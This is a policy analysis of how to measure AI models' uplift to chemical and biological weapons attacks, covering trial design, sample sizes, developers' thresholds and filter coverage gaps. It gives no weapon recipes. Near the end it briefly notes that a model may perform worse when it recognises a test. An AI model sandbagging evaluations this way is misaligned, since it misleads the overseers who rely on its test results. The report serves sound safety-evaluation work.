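Help with known weapons would mainly increase the number of attempts and their chance of success, while help with new weapons could also raise the severity cap. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* notes that Anthropic now focuses on whether its models can replace expert researchers or greatly speed up their work, because it already treats several models as having passed the lower threshold. Anthropic's decisions are hard to compare over time because its *Risk Report* (2026) introduced a revised threshold for new weapons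 in August.

Other developers classify the risk differently. Google DeepMind's safety framework groups chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks as one of four main areas of severe risk, according to its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). In April 2026, the company added a new kind of capability level to the framework in some areas. OpenAI announced in September that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level, but that rating was for cybersecurity.

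Real misuse may involve people with far more skill than the novices in these trials. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked scientists who used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. Trained scientists can already do much of the laboratory work that most of Active Site's participants failed to complete, so the small gains in that trial do not show how much AI would help scientists.

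## What uplift evaluations should measure

Expected deaths depend on how many people attempt attacks, how often they succeed and how many people each successful attack kills. Most uplift trials measure only part of the second factor, usually as an average for novices working on an assigned task. A test meant to inform decisions about the deadliest attacks should report more.

### The whole chain as well as each step

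An attacker has to complete every step, so a test should report how many participants complete all of them. In Active Site's trial, more people produced a harmless virus with AI than without it, but slightly fewer completed the full sequence of steps.

*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials to cover both individual steps and whole plans. Researchers at Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights tested an unreleased AI model with 527 participants, who wrote plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. Experts, who did not know which plans involved AI, rated each step as if all the earlier ones had succeeded, then rated the plan as a whole. Rating steps this way gives the conditional probabilities needed for a risk chain.

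Nobody carried out the plans, so the ratings reflect knowledge more than ability. Romero-Severson and colleagues use the term "real uplift risk" for gains in what people can do in a laboratory.

A success rate for each step can also hide how people deal with mistakes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* proposes separate measures of finding information, planning experiments, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure. Recovery could greatly increase the chance of finishing an attack. If an attack has five steps and each try works 30% of the time, allowing up to three tries at each step instead of one raises that chance from 0.24% to 12%. This assumes the tries are independent and the attacker has the time and materials to repeat a step.

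### The strongest and most persistent participants

A successful attacker would probably be more capable or more determined than the average participant. Suppose experts score plans from 0 to 10, and only plans that score at least 9 would work. Without AI, scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 2, so 0.3% of plans would work. An AI that helped strong participants and misled weak ones could leave the mean at 3.5 but raise the standard deviation to 2.5. Then 1.4% of plans would work, almost five times as many, but comparing average scores would show no effect.

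Trials should publish the distribution of results, although the best results are the least reliable. The top tenth of a group of 77 is about eight people, some of whom were lucky. The highest score depends on one person and tends to rise with the size of the group.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares novices who planned with the AI model Beam to novices who used another model, Kimi K3. Beam's group had a lower maximum score and fewer submissions above zero, but the trial was small and its result was not statistically significant. Researchers can make such comparisons more reliable by choosing a cut-off in advance and retesting the top participants on a new task.

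Uplift evaluations should also measure persistence. In Righetti's model, the 8% of attackers who work for at least a year produce more than half of the science graduates' laboratory successes. A trial could let participants continue for as long as they liked, pay a bonus for finishing and record when each person gave up. It would then show whether AI helps people persist, as well as whether it makes their work more accurate.

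Some participants also use AI much better than others. In a post for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Righetti notes that 40% of Active Site's AI group never uploaded an image, although images might have helped them troubleshoot. The group's average therefore partly reflects unfamiliarity with the tools.

### Experts, novices and small groups

Gupta and colleagues excluded people with a relevant degree, arguing that experts' existing knowledge would inflate the measured effect and that most company safety frameworks focus on whether AI enables people who could not otherwise pose a threat. The first reason is weak because a comparison group of experts without AI would have the same knowledge.

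Critics of novice trials argue that experts will benefit from AI first, because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. If so, evidence of novice uplift would appear only after AI had already helped trained people overcome their particular obstacles. They also point out that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme and probably the anthrax letters involved people with advanced training.

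The main counterargument is that novices far outnumber experts. Righetti estimates that about 130 science graduates could afford to attempt an attack for every person with a doctorate in laboratory biology.

Righetti's model can be used to compare the effects of AI assistance to experts and to novices. On its central values, doubling the PhDs' laboratory success from 20% to 40% adds about 0.11 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic, while doubling the graduates' success from 1% to 2% adds only 0.03 points. Experts therefore matter more if AI multiplies everyone's success by the same factor. But the PhDs' success cannot rise more than fivefold, while the graduates' could rise by a much larger factor, and an increase to 11% would add about 0.3 points. On these figures, expert trials are more urgent while gains are modest, and novice trials become more important as AI takes over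 more of the work.

Experts are harder to study because they are scarce and differ more from one another. A crossover trial reduces this problem by comparing each person with themselves. Everyone does two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, and half use AI first. If r is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, the trial needs about (1 − r) / 2 times as many people as one with separate groups. With a correlation of 0.7, it needs about 15% as many. The method assumes that the tasks are equally hard and that people do not carry over what they learned from the first task to the second.

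The order of the tasks matters. In the study by Gupta and colleagues, one group wrote plans without AI, then spent four hours on a second day revising them with AI. No group revised its plans without AI, so the extra time could explain part of any improvement.

The evidence on experts is thin. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* compares Anthropic's trials, in which experts' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. The second figure fell just short of the twofold gain that Anthropic had set as a warning sign. The company then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. These results have no published margins of error, so they do not establish whether uplift was rising or falling. MCNAIR warns that Anthropic's later decision on whether Mythos 5.1 could help create new weapons may have relied on fewer than ten experts,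 only three of whom assessed chemical weapons.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends reporting uplift separately by type of user and level of expertise. Lone attackers mainly gain information and troubleshooting, while groups can combine that help with pooled skills and equipment. Insiders can bypass checks that would stop others. States may gain less relative to what they can already do, but even a small improvement could have large consequences. A trial of small groups would have to count each team as one participant, so it would need several times as many people as a trial of individuals.

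### Deadlier weapons and greater willingness

Most trials assign participants a weapon, so they cannot show whether AI would lead attackers to choose a deadlier one. Such a change could matter more than a higher success rate. Suppose one kind of attack succeeds 5% of the time and kills 10 people, while another succeeds 0.1% of the time and kills 100,000. The first kind causes an average of 0.5 deaths per attempt, and the second causes 100. If AI moved just 1% of attackers from the first kind to the second, expected deaths would roughly triple, while the overall success rate would fall slightly.

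Researchers could use harmless projects to test whether AI assistance leads people to attempt harder things. They could offer participants an easy project with a small reward and a hard one with a large reward, then compare the choices of people with and without AI. This test assumes that attackers weigh difficulty and ambition in a similar way to the participants.

Trials could also measure severity in more detail. Gupta and colleagues asked experts for the chance that a plan would cause roughly the harm in its scenario, which was at least 100 casualties in most cases. With a single target, a plan that might injure 100 people can score the same as one that might kill 100,000. If experts instead estimated the chance of exceeding each of several death tolls, their answers would give an exceedance curve for each plan.

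OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* distinguishes "High" capabilities, which could amplify existing routes to severe harm, from "Critical" ones, which could create unprecedented routes. High capabilities would mainly change the number of attempts and their success rates, while Critical ones could add a new attack mode.

Willingness to attack is harder to measure, because an ethical trial cannot recruit aspiring attackers. Volunteers' confidence and persistence are indirect evidence at best. Records of real misuse, by contrast, involve people who intended harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) judges uplift in such cases by how AI changes the speed, scale and depth of an attack. These cases have no comparison group, but they could show whether attempts are increasing or attackers are changing their aims.

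### Safeguards on and off

Testing a model without safeguards estimates what it can do, including for someone who steals it or removes the safeguards, while testing it with them estimates what an ordinary user can get from it. The difference between the results shows how much the safeguards reduce uplift. After Gupta and colleagues found uplift for radiological plans, Amazon changed the model's training and content filters. In a second test, the model no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

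*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* accounts for this difference by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor. The factor is 1 for a model open to the public through a company's service and lower for a model with restricted access. It can exceed 1 for a model that anyone can download and modify.

Safeguards also have to be running to work. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological-weapon filters, from May 2025 to April 2026. If filters stopped 99% of dangerous help where they ran, but ran on only 95% of traffic, about 6% of dangerous help would get through instead of 1%, and more if attackers found the unprotected part. Developers should therefore report the share of traffic their safeguards cover along with the results of safeguard tests.

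### How many people a trial needs

Trials usually aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the success rate is p without AI and q with it, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

n = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

| Success without AI | Success with AI | People in each group | Expected successes, without and with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
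| 20% | 40% | 80 | 16 and 32 |
| 5% | 10% | 430 | 22 and 43 |
| 1% | 11% | 85 | 1 and 9 |
| 1% | 2% | 2,300 | 23 and 46 |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 23,500 | 24 and 47 |

When success is rare, detecting a doubling of the success rate takes about 24 successes in the group without AI and 47 in the group with it, so if success becomes ten times rarer, the trial has to be about ten times larger. Detecting even a tenfold increase, from 0.1% to 1%, would require more than 1,000 people in each group.

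A gain too small for a trial to detect could still matter. With the central values of Righetti's model, each extra percentage point in science graduates' laboratory success rate adds about 800 expected deaths a year. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% would take 4,600 participants, 30 times as many as Active Site's trial had.

The true success rate can be well above zero even when nobody in a trial succeeds. If none of 77 people finished, the rate could still be nearly 4%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% would take about 3,000 people with no successes.

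### Substitutes for a very large trial

Harmless proxy tasks let researchers observe real laboratory work safely, but researchers must assume that the proxy is about as hard as the dangerous task and that AI helps equally with both. Proxy tasks also usually leave out acquisition and concealment, so they cannot measure the entire chain.

Researchers can also run a separate trial for each step and combine the results in a model. If an attack has five steps that each succeed 25% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 0.1% of the time. AI would double that rate if it raised each step's success rate to 28.7%. Detecting the doubling would take about 450 people per group for each step, or 2,250 per group in total, about a tenth as many as a direct trial would need. But the combined estimate is too low if volunteers who start at step four are less skilled than the people who would have got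 that far.

Longer trials give more participants time to succeed. If extra months raised the success rate without AI from 1% to 5%, a trial would need 430 people per group instead of 2,300 to detect whether AI doubled that rate. But the result would apply to attackers only if they persisted for as long as the volunteers, and the AI might be out of date by the end of the trial.

Expert judgement can cover steps that are unsafe to test, but it depends on experts knowing which plans would work. In Gupta and colleagues' trial, technical experts gave the AI-assisted biological plans an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties, while specialists in terrorism, crime and security gave them 19.6%. Only the lower figure, which the researchers used, was below their 4% cut-off for biological plans. Forecasts are no more reliable, since most of the specialists Parry and colleagues surveyed overestimated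 how well novices would do in the laboratory.

Benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, are quick to run on every new model. Researchers could calibrate them by checking how increases in scores relate to increases in laboratory success. So far the relationship looks weak, because AI helped the novices in the study by Zhang and colleagues far more than it helped Active Site's novices in the laboratory. Two results are too few to establish a reliable way to convert scores into laboratory success, and the relationship could change as models improve. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* adds that a model may perform worse if it recognises a test.

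Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, warn that poor benchmarks and too much faith in tacit knowledge as a barrier could create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out the complex chemistry needed to make a bomb. This case shows that such a person can succeed, but measuring how often requires a trial.

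### Cost, speed and secrecy

Trials designed for rare outcomes need many participants, which makes them expensive. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 430 people in each group would cost nearly $11 million, and one with 23,500 in each would cost over $580 million.

Righetti's lessons from running the trial partly address the objection that trials are expensive and slow. Benchmarks can be expensive too. Righetti puts the cost of the Virology Capabilities Test at about $0.4 million and that of LAB-Bench, another biology benchmark, at $2.9 million. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, so adding a second AI model is fairly cheap. Righetti considers finding skilled staff, especially people who can run operations, a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked on the trial full-time for more than a year, but permanent teams funded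 by several companies or run by government institutes could work faster.

A trial with 47,000 participants is still impractical, so moderately sized trials of more common steps, combined with a model, seem more useful than direct tests of very rare outcomes.

Laboratory trials are also too slow to run before every release. Companies often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out during Active Site's trial. Righetti proposes running laboratory trials every six months and using calibrated benchmarks for each release in between. If a trial then found more uplift than expected, the company could tighten its safeguards. This works only if the risk in the meantime is tolerable and the company can still control the model, which it cannot do once people have downloaded it.

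Righetti also advises companies to build safeguards before a trial shows that they need them, because good filters take months to develop. Using the filters early would help developers make them block fewer legitimate scientific questions by mistake.

Detailed results could help attackers by revealing which steps AI makes easier and which remain difficult. Evaluators can publish success rates for the whole chain and share the details only with vetted reviewers, but other researchers then cannot check the step-by-step estimates. Expert trials carry a greater risk of helping attackers than novice trials because their tasks may involve new research, and Righetti expects them to need closer oversight.

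The objection about false precision is harder to answer. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) point out in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that estimates for rare catastrophes depend on debatable assumptions and may produce a very wide range instead of a clear threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reaches a similar conclusion about biology. But a decision based only on average scores depends on the same unknowns and leaves them unstated. Publishing the range and its assumptions at least lets others see which assumptions affect the decision.

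### From a result to a decision

Developers differ in whose abilities they consider, what they compare AI with and how they decide that a model needs stronger protection. The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the rule in Amazon's trial. Google's description of attackers and its baseline for comparison come from earlier versions of its framework.

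| Developer and threshold | Who might get help | Stated comparison | Basis for the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical training | None | Written argument about risk |
| Anthropic, new weapons | Well-funded teams with recent PhDs | For example, the best AI of 2023 | Written argument about risk |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Tools available in 2021 | Evaluations and judgement |
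| Google | Attackers with low to medium resources | Tools other than generative AI | Alert threshold, then further analysis |
| Amazon's trial | People with some relevant training but no degree | Internet search | Statistical tests set in advance |

Anthropic says that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis. This flexibility lets companies use new evidence, but it makes their decisions hard for outsiders to predict or check. Thresholds can also be vaguely worded. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says it is unclear whether OpenAI's High threshold means enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them, which among Righetti's 20 million science graduates would be either 2,000 people or all 20 million.

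Amazon's rule is the most precise. To count as material uplift, a gain had to be statistically significant and at least 10% of the measure's range, for both new and revised plans. This rule could miss large changes in small probabilities. If AI raised a plan's chance of causing mass casualties from 2% to 6%, expected deaths could triple, but the gain of four percentage points would fall below the 10% threshold.

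The rule also required the plans' average chance of success to exceed a cut-off based on past plots. For releasing a weapon, the cut-off was 55% for chemical plans, because attackers had used an agent in 214 of 387 recorded plots. It was 7% for radiological plans, because they had done so in 3 of 42. This made the cut-off easier for a model to exceed when past success was rarer. Only the radiological plans met both this requirement and the one for material uplift.

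Comparing each new model with other recent models can hide gradual increases in risk. Google's framework lets the company consider whether similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, since releasing one more might then add little risk. The Beam trial followed similar reasoning by using Kimi K3 as its baseline. But if each of ten successive models gave 10% more help than the last, no single release would look important, although the tenth would give 2.6 times as much help as the original baseline. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's baseline of 2021 tools, avoids this problem but is harder to recreate in a trial each year.

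The burden of proof matters as much as the threshold. Amazon's rule required evidence of uplift, which small trials rarely provide. Anthropic instead strengthened its safeguards in 2025 because it could no longer rule out significant help to people with basic scientific training. OpenAI reasoned similarly about cyberattacks in 2026, when it said it could not rule out critical capabilities. Under this approach, a small trial tends to lead to stronger safeguards because it can rule out less.

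Raman and colleagues recommend leaving a safety margin for such uncertainty and tolerating a lower probability of harm the more severe the harm would be. Google's alert thresholds provide one kind of margin, since they are meant to warn the company before a model reaches a dangerous level.

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* proposes a more explicit rule. It would require action when a model of the attack chain gives at least a 10% chance that AI multiplies the success rate by more than a chosen factor, such as two. The increase would also have to come from the steps that most limit attackers.

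Active Site's trial covered only part of a chain, but its results show how much such a rule could depend on which estimate is used. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, the completion rates imply about an 8% chance that AI at least doubled success at the core tasks, which would not require action. The researchers' later Bayesian estimate for a typical single task implies about a 14% chance of a doubling, which would require action.
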